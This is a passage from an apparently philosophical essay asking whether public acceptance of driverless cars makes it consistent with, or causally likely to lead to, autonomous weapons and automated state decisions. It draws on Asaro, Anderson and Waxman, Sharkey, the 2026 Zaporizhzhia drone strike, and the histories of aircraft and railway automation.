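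Critics of autonomous weapons must also explain how these differ from existing long-range weapons, since a cruise missile has no reasons for killing anyone either. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Robert Sparrow, Jenkins and Purves themselves argue that one proposed difference, that autonomous weapons fail to show respect for the enemy, is illusory. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins acknowledge that critics have struggled to explain why it should matter whether a machine or a person kills a soldier.

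### Authority that nobody may hand to a machine

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Who is Responsible for Autonomous Weapons?*, the philosopher Peter Asaro, who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009, believes these weapons raise very different moral and legal issues from driverless cars. His central claim, which does not depend on how the weapon works internally, is that nobody can legitimately delegate to an automated process the authority to start using lethal force. He holds that in each case a human being has a duty to make an informed and considered decision before taking a life.

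Asaro separates whether a machine could make these decisions to an acceptable standard from whether it ought to make them at all. He argues that even a machine that was measurably better than people would need a person to review its decisions. If it were better at recognising civilians, an army should use it to advise soldiers. A commander can pass authority to a subordinate, because the subordinate is also responsible for using it properly, but a machine cannot take on that responsibility. The person reviewing the machine's decisions needs training, information and time to think, so having someone approve a stream of targets on a screen is not enough. Others call a related requirement meaningful human control.

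Asaro also thinks that the laws of war leave too much to judgement for a program to apply them. Soldiers must decide whether an attack would cause too much harm to civilians for the military advantage they expect, and Asaro holds that they partly settle the relevant values as they make that judgement. Dombrovszki regards this question as a calculation, which machines do better than people. If Asaro is right, the question has no correct answer that a machine could find more often than a person.

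Asaro says that similar arguments might apply beyond killing, to automated decisions about arrest, detention, surveillance, deportation, eviction, healthcare and voting rights. In his view, when the state decides about someone's rights, a human official must take the final decision, because due process includes the right to question a rule and whether it fits the case. This groups weapons with governance decisions and separates both from cars. MacIntosh disagrees and says we could make robots into "perfect administrators and enforcers of law", free of human bias. But a perfect enforcer would need a law that already settled every case, and Asaro denies that any law does.

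An advisory system only partly solves a problem with his principle, because some people whom the machine would have spared will die if humans overrule good advice or take too long to follow it. The principle also depends on the claim that killing is bound to be arbitrary unless a human decides about each person. But a commander who thinks carefully before sending a weapon to a place where only enemy troops are present has exercised some judgement, even without choosing the individuals. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the assumption, common to nearly every critique of these weapons, that using them is unacceptable because they are not human.

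The principle is also too broad if it applies to every right. The law requires drivers to stop at a red light even though no official has considered each driver's case, and people generally accept this as legitimate. Chesterman accepts that an algorithm can give fair and consistent results where similar facts should lead to similar treatment. Approving a straightforward benefit claim may be closer to operating a traffic light than to deporting someone.

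### What separates driving from killing and governing

Chesterman divides the problem of autonomy into three questions. Driverless cars mainly raise the question of how to manage risk. Autonomous weapons also raise the question of whether it is moral for a machine to perform certain functions at all. When public authorities use algorithms to decide about people's rights, the question is whether the decisions are legitimate, because they may treat people merely as means. Better performance addresses only the question about risk, so the argument from consistency works only if morality and legitimacy raise no concerns beyond risk. Anderson and Waxman come close to saying this about weapons.

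*Autonomy Is the New Black* observes that people debate how to program cars ethically, but debate whether it is ethical to make weapons autonomous. That could reflect a real difference between cars and weapons, or it could be the bias that Dombrovszki complains about. To decide which, we need to look at how the two differ.

One possible difference is that a weapon aims at harm, while a car causes it as a side effect. Scheutz and Malle write that the car is not designed to use lethal force on purpose, though its physical structure makes it capable of being a lethal force. If nobody had been hurt, the car would still have done its job, but a weapon sent to kill a group of soldiers would have failed unless they surrendered or ran away. Wheeler makes the related point that autonomous weapons will decide whether to take lives routinely, not only in emergencies. This difference is less relevant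 to government agencies, where an official who refuses a claim may hurt the claimant but usually aims to apply the rules.

Consent is a weaker way to distinguish cars from weapons. Passengers agree to get into a driverless car. Purves and colleagues point out that they choose the destination and, in Google's car at the time, could take back control, so they give up less than passengers on a bus. Pedestrians, however, have not agreed to anything. A more convincing difference is that pedestrians share in the benefit, because everyone who uses the streets is at some risk and gains if there are fewer crashes. The gain may not be equal, since Nautilus reports that people want their own car to protect its occupants first. A soldier gains nothing from an enemy weapon that is better at finding him. Civilians near him might gain from it, though, and a benefit claimant might gain from a computer that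 makes correct decisions faster. Shared benefit therefore distinguishes the car from the weapon for the people the weapon targets, but not for everyone it puts at risk.

Cars and weapons also differ in whether people can agree on what counts as doing better. With cars, they can start by counting deaths and injuries per mile, though they may disagree about how to compare one road with another. With weapons, a lower error rate can mean fewer civilians killed or fewer fighters missed. Suppose a village has 1,000 adults, 20 of them fighters. A machine picks out 19 of the fighters and, by mistake, 12 civilians. Soldiers doing the same job pick out 14 of the fighters and 10 civilians. The machine makes 13 mistakes and the soldiers make 16, but the machine would kill two more civilians. Whether it outperforms the soldiers depends on how we weigh a dead civilian against a fighter who gets away.

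Investigators may not even agree afterwards about who was a civilian. According to guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, and whether an act counts as direct participation depends on how much harm it is likely to do, how directly it causes that harm and whether it is designed to support one side against the other.

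Defenders of autonomous weapons also propose different standards for them to meet. According to *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin asks only that they do better than the average human soldier. That may not be a high standard, as a US Army study from the Iraq War found a very large number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to or had witnessed without reporting. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) would require them to match the average legal compliance of weapons with a human in the loop, such as drones. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics demand more than the law requires in distinguishing civilians from combatants.

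Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI discusses concerns that would remain even if autonomous weapons complied perfectly with the law, including the significance of choosing not to use force. The law often permits an attack without requiring it, so a soldier who lets an enemy go and a machine that kills the same man can both be acting legally. If we judged armies only by their legal errors, we would therefore rate a merciful army and a merciless one as equally good.

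A weapon also faces an enemy who wants it to misjudge what it sees, while few road users, however careless, try to do this to a car. Wheeler describes an experiment in which researchers changed a few pixels in images of cars that a neural network had learned to recognise. The images looked the same to people, but the network no longer classified them as cars. Its designers could add the altered images to its training, though Wheeler suspects that this may only move the weakness elsewhere, like flattening a lump under a carpet. An enemy has every reason to look for such weaknesses, so a weapon's record in tests or in the last battle is a poor guide to how it will do in the next one. This is a reason to doubt that a weapon will meet the condition in conclusion 4, not to refuse one that does. People can deceive human soldiers too, and benefit fraudsters also learn how a system works.

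The remaining candidate is legitimate authority. A car company needs permission to use the road, but it has no authority over pedestrians and no right to hurt them. Soldiers, police officers and officials act for the state, and may do things to people that nobody else may do. The traffic light shows that a machine can exercise a little of this authority without any problem. I suggest this is acceptable, even though no person approves each red light, because the rule is public, a known authority answers for it, and a driver with a good excuse can put it to a court. A driver can contest a fine afterwards, and a claimant who receives reasons can contest a refusal, but people killed by a weapon cannot contest the decision to kill them.

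### Hard cases

Neither military use nor a life at stake is enough to make delegation wrong. Some fighter jets have a system that takes over the controls when the pilot is about to fly into the ground, pulls the aircraft up and hands the controls back. It makes a life-and-death decision without waiting for a person, yet none of the differences between cars and weapons counts against it. It is designed to save the pilot, who benefits if it works, its mistakes are easy to recognise, and it does not face an opponent who changes tactics.

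A ship's gun that fires at missiles is a weapon, but its targets have nobody on board. The enemy may send decoys, though firing at one mostly wastes ammunition. Stray rounds could hit people nearby, and the navy can manage that risk much as a car maker manages the risk of a crash, by testing the machine and limiting where and when it operates.

Suppose the same gun, with the same settings, fires at an aircraft with a crew. The gun is no more autonomous than before, but a mistake could now destroy a friendly plane or an airliner. It is also harder to distinguish the aim from a side effect. Destroying the aircraft would protect the ship even if the crew ejected safely, so in a sense the gun targets only the aircraft. But it is a stretch to call the crew's deaths a side effect of blowing up the plane they are sitting in. A rule that separates weapons that target people from weapons that target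 objects would have to address this case explicitly. If the gun may fire, it is because the ship is defending itself against an attack, not because driverless cars may make decisions.

An anti-personnel landmine attacks whoever steps on it, without anyone deciding to attack that person. It is a poor precedent for accepting autonomous weapons, because most states have agreed to ban it under the 1997 Ottawa treaty. *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016) points out that mines laid in a marked area, fenced off from civilians, can defend a fixed site. The fence prevents many mistakes, but there is still no human who decides whom the mine kills.

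A mine that could recognise civilians would be an improvement, but it creates a difficulty for Purves and colleagues. They concede that their objection applies to this mine and not to an ordinary one, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They allow that protecting civilians may outweigh the objection, but it is odd that making a weapon more discriminating should create a new objection to it. Asaro's principle avoids this result because it counts against both mines, neither of which leaves the decision to a person.

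The last case is a driverless police car that an officer orders to ram a suspect. It may have the same software as a taxi, but it uses force on behalf of the state against someone who will try to get out of its way. The officer has decided to use force and can be held responsible for it, while the car calculates the speed and angle. If the officer only ordered the car to stop the suspect, and it chose ramming over following at a distance, the machine has made the decision that Asaro wants to reserve for a person. So the line can't be drawn between cars and weapons, because a car given a different job can raise the same objection as a weapon.

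The strongest differences in these cases are the aim of harming someone and the use of the state's authority against them. But it is hard to say whether an attack aims to harm someone when the target is a vehicle with people inside, and in routine administration the use of authority is a reason for safeguards rather than a complete ban on automation. There are good reasons to doubt claims that a weapon outperforms people, since there is no agreed measure of performance and an opponent is involved, but better testing could weaken both reasons. Consent is a weak difference because pedestrians haven't agreed to the risk from self-driving cars.

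This is enough to reject premise 3 as it stands. Someone can accept driverless cars and refuse autonomous weapons without contradiction. It is harder to consistently accept the ship's gun firing at a crewed aircraft and refuse a drone that attacks a military truck on similar evidence, because both use force on behalf of a state and both are likely to kill the people inside. A defender of the gun could say that the ship is under attack and its crew has only seconds to respond. That would justify the gun only while both were true, and it would not cover a drone that spends hours looking for a truck.

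## How acceptance in transport could lead to delegation elsewhere

People can consistently accept driverless cars and refuse autonomous weapons, but according to the causal argument, accepting the cars makes it more likely that they will end up living with both. Anderson and Waxman (2012) set out much of this argument in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*. They predicted that lethal autonomous machines would "inevitably" reach the battlefield, one small step at a time. Better sensors and computers would make the machines possible, and armies would want them because combat was speeding up and politicians were under pressure to protect soldiers and civilians. Against critics who thought the United States could hold the technology back by not developing it, they argued that driverless cars and civilian drones would spread it anyway.

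A year later, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Anderson and Waxman called increasing automation "frankly inevitable" and cited self-driving cars and high-frequency trading as signs that it was happening across technology in general. They also claimed that people who accept driverless cars will probably come to expect the same technology in war, a claim they repeated in 2015.

Their prediction is more modest than the word "inevitable" suggests. They expected automation everywhere, but thought that genuine autonomy in weapons would "probably remain rare for the foreseeable future". They also denied that the technology was beyond human control, and wanted governments to develop shared standards for it, but they rejected a treaty. They argued that the states most likely to build the weapons would take little notice of a treaty, and that nobody would agree on what it covered,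 because the human role would shrink too gradually for anyone to say when a weapon had become autonomous. They also thought compliance would be hard to secure while civilian products used the same technology. Their further concern that a ban would rule out weapons that might spare civilians is a reason to oppose a ban, not a reason to expect it to fail.

*Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) describes a similar drift and draws the opposite lesson. Slijper wrote it for PAX, a Dutch peace organisation that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. He doesn't necessarily object to armies using AI for take-off, landing, navigation and refuelling. The slope he describes is that arms manufacturers keep adding functions that bring their products closer to choosing targets. PAX surveyed 50 arms makers and rated 30 of them "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and 4 "best practice". The ratings partly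 reflect how companies deal with questionnaires, since a firm that worked on this technology under strict internal rules would still count as high concern if it neither published the rules nor replied. Slijper wants governments to pass new laws before the weapons arrive, and companies to promise publicly not to help build them.

Sharkey (2012) replied to Anderson and Waxman's 2012 essay in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* ("evitable" means avoidable). A roboticist himself, he complained that they credited "leading roboticists" with work on making machines obey the laws of war but cited only Ronald Arkin, whose software depended on sensing systems that nobody had yet built. He thought the pressure on armies to automate made a ban urgent, because without one, military necessity would sooner or later lead them to use autonomous weapons, "ready or not".

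Both sides therefore expect gradual change under military pressure, but disagree about whether an agreement could withstand that pressure. They say much less about how public acceptance of self-driving cars would contribute to the change. It could make parts cheaper, change attitudes, make the next step in delegation easier or add to the competition between armies.

### Shared parts and know-how

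If people buy driverless cars, they fund better cameras, computers and object recognition, which arms makers can also use. Slijper notes that technology companies have made most of the progress in AI, mainly for civilian purposes.

A drone strike in Ukraine shows that civilian parts can end up in weapons that choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone, a Molniya, killed a 19-year-old student and two men near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026), a New York Times report, gives the account of Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage. People had programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station. Once close, it chose its exact target by itself, most likely the propane tanks, which its makers had trained it to recognise. It then hit a wall and exploded.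 Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* adds that it had failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below. On this account, the drone had targeted an object, not the people it killed, and crashed before reaching it.

The evidence that the drone chose its own target is good but not conclusive. The drones had no antennas, and none of the half-dozen in the group sent out radio signals. This suggests that nobody was steering them, but a drone that flies to preset coordinates doesn't need an antenna either. The better evidence comes from the onboard computer, a Jetson Orin from the US company Nvidia, which was not encrypted. Ukrainian officials say they found terrain images for navigation and code showing what kinds of target the drone had been trained to attack. Outsiders can't verify their account of the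 code, and Ukraine is a party to the war. Nvidia confirmed that the reporters' photographs showed its product, but Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the reporters had seen two other drones, and that the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians does not appear in the article.

Versions of Nvidia's Jetson Orin module start at $249 and fall outside US export controls, according to Tom's Hardware. Ukrainian investigators have linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. Nvidia says it sells the module to students, developers and startups, and does not sell it in Russia, but resellers sell it widely.

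None of this shows that public acceptance of driverless cars mattered. A Russian arms maker can buy a small computer from a reseller whether or not the public trusts driverless taxis. To link the purchase to cars, somebody would have to show that demand for driverless cars made such computers much cheaper or better than they would otherwise have been. That is possible, but these computers have many other buyers and would still be on sale if a city refused driverless cars. Companies can also research driverless cars for years while the public refuses to ride in them, so evidence that the research contributed would not show that acceptance did.

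Know-how may transfer less easily than hardware. In 2012, Anderson and Waxman thought that the software for deciding when to fire would not differ much from the software an elder-care robot uses to decide when to take emergency action. Sharkey distinguishes the easy problem of choosing a less damaging munition when civilians are near a target, for which the US military already had a program, from the hard problem of deciding whether to attack at all. If 200 children are in a school near the target, the right software might reduce the deaths from 200 to 50, but it can't determine whether the attack is worth the lives of 50 children. A machine doesn't learn to make that judgment by driving either. One company in the PAX survey replied that its work on autonomy was "only for the mobility" of its ground vehicle.

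A crude weapon can work without the judgement needed to attack lawfully, which is the hard part to build. As Anderson and Waxman put it, "Autonomous and unlawful is easy". Parts shared with transport systems therefore help most with the weapons that both they and their critics least want, such as a drone that can recognise a propane tank but can't judge who is standing nearby.

### Changed attitudes

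If attitudes carry over from cars to weapons, people who are familiar with automation should be more willing to accept it in war. *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023) comes close to testing this. The researchers surveyed representative samples of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for autonomous vehicles, surgery, weapons and cyber defence from 1 (very unsupportive) to 4 (very supportive). The researchers, who registered the study in advance, expected familiarity with AI to increase support in general. They expected weapons to be an exception because people hear a lot about them but have hardly any experience of using them.

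People with more knowledge and experience of AI and similar technologies were more likely to support every use except weapons. Opposition to military uses rose slightly between the two surveys. People who used ride-sharing apps, and so already let someone else drive, were more positive about autonomous vehicles. Delegating a task to another person seems to make it easier to delegate the same task to a machine.

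This is evidence against the claim about attitudes, but it doesn't refute it. The survey measured familiarity with AI and similar technologies, not years of riding in driverless cars, which were still rare in 2020. It also compared different people over a short period, whereas Anderson and Waxman were predicting how a society would change over decades. Adversaries' weapons development may affect opinion more than driverless cars do. Horowitz and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which support for developing AI for warfare rose from 30% to 45% if adversaries were developing similar weapons. Opposition also extends beyond the United States. Slijper cites an Ipsos poll in 26 countries in which 61% of respondents opposed lethal autonomous weapons.

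According to *Responsible (use of) AI*, the psychologists Bigman and Gray found that people preferred a human to make moral decisions in driving, medicine and war, and could do so even when the AI had outperformed humans. This reluctance could slow delegation in all these fields, but since it includes driving, public acceptance of driverless cars would show that experience can overcome it. *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning* mentions other research in which people's earlier exposure to machine decisions played a crucial part in their confidence in ethical AI. This supports the claim about attitudes, at least to the extent that confidence in one kind of decision carries over to another.

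There is some reason to think that accepting machine decisions in transport often doesn't lead people to accept them elsewhere. *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* reviews experiments in which people objected to particular machine decisions rather than to all of them. They would let a human, but not a machine, decide to medicate a patient by force. Yet they accepted both human and robot nurses who disobeyed an order that might violate the patient's autonomy. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, however, describes experiments in which people thought it more permissible for a robot than for a human to sacrifice one person to save four, and another experiment that found no such difference.

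People may also accept a driverless car without accepting that it should decide who lives. Some of the experts interviewed for *‘That’s just weird’* doubted that cars should have autonomy in ethically difficult collisions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decision-making, participants who agreed with a robot adviser gave their own reasons, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Someone who accepts the car only as a convenient way to get to work has formed no new view about killing that they could apply to weapons.

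Attitudes to autonomous weapons can also soften for reasons unrelated to driverless cars. Sharkey blames the way some roboticists describe their machines. Arkin's design included a variable called guilt, a number that rose with each violation the system registered. Once the number passed a threshold, the weapon would stop firing, much as a thermostat turns off the heating. Sharkey worries that politicians who hear about robots with guilt and compassion will conclude that engineers are about to solve the moral problem. If he is right, public distrust of driverless cars would offer little protection, because the danger comes from what military researchers tell lawmakers.

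### Cheaper next steps

Volokh's example of street cameras, where paying for the first step removes an objection to the second, has a close military equivalent. Anderson and Waxman imagine a small armed robot that scouts ahead of soldiers in a town. At first it looks for enemy weapons and alerts an operator, who decides whether to fire. In the next version, the robot starts the attack and the operator can only veto it. Later it fires on its own and asks for permission only if it expects civilian harm above a certain level. If the enemy learns to jam the radio link, one remedy is to cut the link and let the robot rely on its own programming. Each version reuses nearly everything in the one before, so the army pays only for the changes.

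Drones in Ukraine have followed a similar path. Kramer reports that in earlier models, AI handled only the "last mile", after a remote pilot had selected the target. A drone that can do this already has a camera and a computer able to recognise objects, so letting it select the target as well mostly requires different software.

In 2012, Sharkey warned that once engineers have built a robot that moves and finds people on its own, arming it will be "a relatively simple add-on". He pointed to the Predator drone, which the US armed in February 2001. Adding the weapon last also creates a legal problem, because states that have joined the relevant protocol to the Geneva Conventions must review new weapons, but an unarmed robot isn't a weapon. A prohibition may therefore come only after somebody has developed the whole system.

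A step from road transport to weapons is harder to find. The closest example in the PAX report is a listing for the vehicle maker Volvo, which Slijper links to self-driving armoured vehicles. A company that can make a lorry drive itself would find it easier to do the same with an armoured vehicle, and somebody could then add a gun. But driving software doesn't select people to shoot, and doing so would require different software and a decision to use it.

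Low cost also removes only one reason for refusing, without giving anyone a reason to go ahead. In 2012, Anderson and Waxman noted that South Korea had deployed a sentry robot designed to tell enemies from harmless objects and shoot, but had limited it to alerting human operators, who decided whether to fire. The country had already paid for most of the machine and still did not let it make that decision. In the PAX survey, one company said its policy prohibited developing any system capable of firing without human intervention. A company can drop such a policy when a customer offers enough money, which is why Slijper wants laws as well as promises.

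### Competition and the speed of combat

Armies also automate because their enemies do. Anderson and Waxman describe an unmanned fighter aircraft that manoeuvres too fast for detailed human control. Its weapons and the enemy's defences both have to keep up. A law-abiding state might even need more autonomy to defend itself against a crude weapon that it would never use. Slijper adds that unmanned systems keep soldiers out of danger and can work where remote control is impossible.

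Sharkey also takes this pressure seriously, and asks what would stop a state losing a war from copying a rival whose autonomous weapons gave it a strong advantage. In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful if a state's survival were at stake, and he thinks governments could easily say the same about armed robots.

The war in Ukraine supports this. Drone pilots have become prime targets, which makes pilotless drones attractive, and both sides have experimented with them. According to Meduza, Ukraine has run tests in Russian-annexed Crimea of systems that select their own targets. In Zaporizhzhia, defenders have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse Russian drones' image recognition, giving Russian engineers a reason to improve it.

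But speed does not explain the strike on the petrol station. A crew facing several incoming missiles has seconds to respond, whereas a petrol station doesn't move, so a person could have taken all day to choose a propane tank from a photograph. The attackers gained a drone that needed no pilot or radio link and could aim more accurately than one flying to preset coordinates. These are military advantages, but they don't make human decisions impossible. The argument from speed, which applies to missile defence, therefore cannot justify every autonomous weapon.

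Military pressure doesn't always defeat a weapons ban. Anderson and Waxman say that the ban on poison gas has survived "with very considerable effectiveness", although they regard the treaty against anti-personnel mines as an exception to the usual pattern. In their 2012 essay they also attribute the success of the international ban on blinding lasers in considerable part to military officers who disliked the weapon. Sharkey takes the treaties on mines and cluster munitions as his models. In 2012 he saw little substantial use of either weapon since the treaties, even though the United States, Russia and China had not signed them. But Russia and Ukraine, neither of which joined the treaty on cluster munitions, have both used these weapons since 2022, so the ban has restrained non-members less in a major war than it did in peacetime.

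Competition is the best explanation among the four routes for why armies adopt autonomous weapons, but it has the least to do with cars. Generals who fear losing a war have a reason to adopt these weapons whether or not civilians trust self-driving taxis.

### Which came first

Driverless cars came too late to explain the fully automatic modes of Phalanx and Aegis, two weapon systems used on US warships. Military use can also influence civilian transport. By 2012, nearly one in three US Air Force aircraft was remotely piloted, and Anderson and Waxman expected such aircraft to transform civil aviation.

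The dates don't settle whether acceptance of driverless cars has contributed to more recent autonomous weapons. According to Ukraine, Russia began testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia in May 2026, when driverless cars had already been in the news for years. Comparing countries would be more informative than comparing dates. If acceptance of the cars matters, countries that accepted them early should also adopt autonomous weapons earlier, or with less opposition, than countries with similar armies and enemies. A finding that countries adopted the weapons in step with the threat of war, regardless of whether people had accepted driverless cars, would count against the causal argument.

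The link looks weaker still for government decisions. A program that works out who owes money to a welfare agency needs no cameras or object recognition, and no enemy forces an agency to decide within seconds. The evidence on weapons gives no reason to assume that public trust in machines will carry over from transport to welfare decisions, though it could.

### A common cause

Driverless cars and autonomous weapons may both be spreading because of cheaper sensors, faster computers and better software. Anderson and Waxman often write as if this were so, for instance when they call automation a feature "of technology generally". If it is, acceptance of the cars could be a reliable sign that the weapons are coming, even if it does nothing to bring them about.

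In a made-up example, the technology becomes cheap and good in 800 of 1,000 possible futures. People accept driverless cars in 720 of those 800 futures and in 20 of the other 200. Armies adopt autonomous weapons in 70% of the 800 futures and 10% of the 200, whether or not people accept the cars.

| | Futures | With autonomous weapons | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People accept driverless cars | 740 | 506 | 68% |
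| People refuse them | 260 | 74 | 28% |
| All | 1,000 | 580 | 58% |

An observer who saw people accept driverless cars would be right to raise their estimate of the chance that armies adopt the weapons from 58% to 68%. But a law against the cars would leave that chance at 58%, because adoption of the weapons depends only on the technology. Deciding whether to refuse a first step therefore requires the probability of the bad outcome if we bring about a refusal, rather than its probability in cases where people happen to refuse. Using the second probability here would wrongly suggest that banning the cars cuts the risk from 68% to 28%.

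Money from car buyers might speed up the common cause a little, and decades of safe driving might change opinions in ways that a survey from 2020 could not detect. Either effect would partly support the slippery-slope argument against driverless cars. But opponents would also have to show that the effect was large enough to justify giving up safer or more convenient transport, and the evidence so far suggests that it is small compared with the effect of military competition.

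A common cause doesn't show that a ban on the weapons would be futile either, because a treaty only has to stop one use of the technology. Poison gas and useful industrial chemicals share ingredients, yet Anderson and Waxman accept that the Chemical Weapons Convention works, largely because states agree on what is forbidden. Their case against a ban therefore depends mainly on the difficulty of defining an autonomous weapon. They may exaggerate that difficulty. They expect responsible states to program early weapons with simple rules, such as not firing if there is a person within a certain distance of the target, and a treaty could contain a rule like that.

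Checking whether armies obeyed the rule would be harder. A drone that follows a target its pilot chose can look the same as one that chooses its own, and a software update could give the first drone that ability. In Zaporizhzhia, investigators could read the drone's code only because nobody had encrypted it.

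## How far automation in transport has gone, and where it has stopped

If accepting one machine decision leads people to accept the next, the effect should be easiest to see within transport. A driverless taxi is much more like a car with cruise control than like a weapon, and the taxi and the car often have the same regulators and passengers. If delegation has repeatedly stopped even within transport, it is hard to argue that driverless cars will inevitably lead people to delegate decisions in weapons or government, which is a much larger step.

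*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a machine's level of autonomy, meaning how little human help it needs, from its scope, meaning how much it does. Designers often trade one for the other. A driverless metro train needs nobody on board, but it only starts, stops and opens its doors on a track that nothing else uses. An airliner's automation does much more, but two pilots watch over it.

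### Aircraft

Pilots have shared control with machines for over a century. In 1914 Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an autopilot in Paris that kept his aircraft level while his hands were off the controls. An autopilot makes the small, continuous decisions about how to move the control surfaces, and the pilots choose the course and height. In 1965 a British European Airways jet touched down automatically at Heathrow with passengers on board. Pilots still land most flights by hand, and airlines use automatic landing mainly in poor visibility. Aviation authorities must first approve the aircraft, runway equipment and crew training, and the pilots decide whether to continue or break off the landing.

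Collision avoidance goes further, because the machine's decision overrides a person's. Most airliners carry equipment called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft by their radio signals. If two aircraft get dangerously close, their computers coordinate instructions, called resolution advisories, for one crew to climb and the other to descend.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels were converging at the same height near Überlingen, in southern Germany. A controller at the Swiss company Skyguide noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. According to SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference site, the planes' onboard collision-avoidance systems issued advisories at about the same time, for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's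 crew followed the advisory, so both aircraft descended and collided. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

Albright (2012), who writes about accidents for other pilots, thinks it unfair to blame the Tupolev's crew. US regulations told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, did not cover the conflict. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the German investigators also criticised ICAO's rules, which they found ambiguous enough for national regulators and manufacturers to interpret differently. There had already been a near miss in January 2001, when a trainee controller in Japan gave an instruction that conflicted with the advisories on two Japan Airlines jets carrying 677 people. Albright says the jets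 missed each other by 35 feet.

ICAO then changed its procedures. Pilots must now follow an advisory even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

Regulators took this step towards greater delegation deliberately, after an accident, because the two advisories only work as a pair. A crew that relies on its own judgement, or on a controller who can't see the advisories, may steer into the path of the other aircraft. That reasoning doesn't extend to choosing routes, and more than twenty years later controllers still decide who flies where. Delegation has gone a little further within the manoeuvre itself, which the autopilot can fly on some Airbus models. But Überlingen doesn't show that people should always defer to automation. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, software acting on a faulty sensor kept pushing the nose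 down against the pilots' efforts.

### One pilot in the cruise

The history of the cockpit looks like a slope. In the 1940s, a long-haul airliner might carry a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment replaced the radio operator, then the navigator, then the engineer, and by the 1980s most new airliners needed only the two pilots. The obvious next step is to have one pilot at the controls in cruise while the other rests, and after that to have only one pilot on board.

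The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began studying both ideas in 2021. In June 2025, a risk assessment by researchers led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre concluded that an equivalent level of safety to normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated", as quoted by African Pilot. A disclaimer in EASA's *D-9 Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* makes clear that this is the contractors' opinion, but EASA acted on it. AIN's *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations* (2025) reports that the agency wanted more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead.

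The finding is that whoever wants to remove the second pilot has the burden of proof and hasn't met it, which is a weaker claim than "one pilot is more dangerous". According to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*, EASA will reconsider the cruise proposal only when somebody has built and rigorously tested a "smart cockpit" that can manage workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide a safe backup by itself. According to a paper submitted to ICAO's assembly later in 2025, early research suggested that the pilot left alone would be more tired, which undercuts the claim that the scheme would reduce fatigue, and the pilot would sometimes have to leave the cockpit to use the toilet.

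Automating the flying of an aircraft is easier than replacing what the second pilot does when the first falls ill or makes a mistake. FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* includes a picture of an Airbus A350 that taxied, took off and landed itself while its two pilots held their hands over the controls.

EASA had already moved its target for the new rules from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*, so it would not be due to revisit its position until then. Cockpit crews have stayed at two for about forty years. Someone who believes that single-pilot airliners are inevitable can call the postponement only a delay, but if no delay, however long, would count against that prediction, it is no guide to whether anyone should have refused the autopilot.

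### Railways

Railway engineers grade automation by what staff still do. On some lines the train drives itself between stations, while a driver in the cab closes the doors, starts the train and takes over if something goes wrong. On others there is no driver but an attendant travels on board, and on the most automated lines the train runs with no staff on board.

London has had trains that drive themselves between stations since the Victoria line opened in 1968. Almost sixty years later, there is still a driver in every cab. The Docklands Light Railway, which opened there in 1987, has never had drivers in cabs, but an attendant on each train operates the doors and can drive if necessary. Passengers have long accepted these trains, but this has not led the Underground to remove its drivers. The usual explanations are the cost of converting old lines, the difficulty of evacuating people from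 narrow tunnels and opposition from the unions.

A stopping point like this can move, as it did in Paris. Line 14 opened in 1998 without drivers. The operator then converted Line 1, which dates from 1900, and by the end of 2012 all trains on that line ran without drivers. It first had to install barriers with doors along the platforms to keep people off the track. Experience on Line 14 probably made the decision to convert Line 1 easier, as the causal argument would predict. Yet most lines in Paris still have drivers, including some whose trains largely drive themselves.

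Both cities had the technology and a public used to it, but the lines differed in whether anyone thought conversion was worth the price. Every conversion automated the same decision, which was when to accelerate and brake on a protected track. Staff in a control room still decide how many trains to run and what to do when one breaks down.

### Cars and driverless taxis

Level 2 cars, which need constant supervision, are common, though many drivers find it hard to keep watching the road. Countries that apply UN vehicle rules also allow level 3 cars, whose drivers may look away. The first version of the UN rule, agreed in 2020, applied only up to 60 km/h on roads without pedestrians or cyclists, and in 2022 governments agreed to raise the limit to 130 km/h. Level 3 cars are still very rare, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers.

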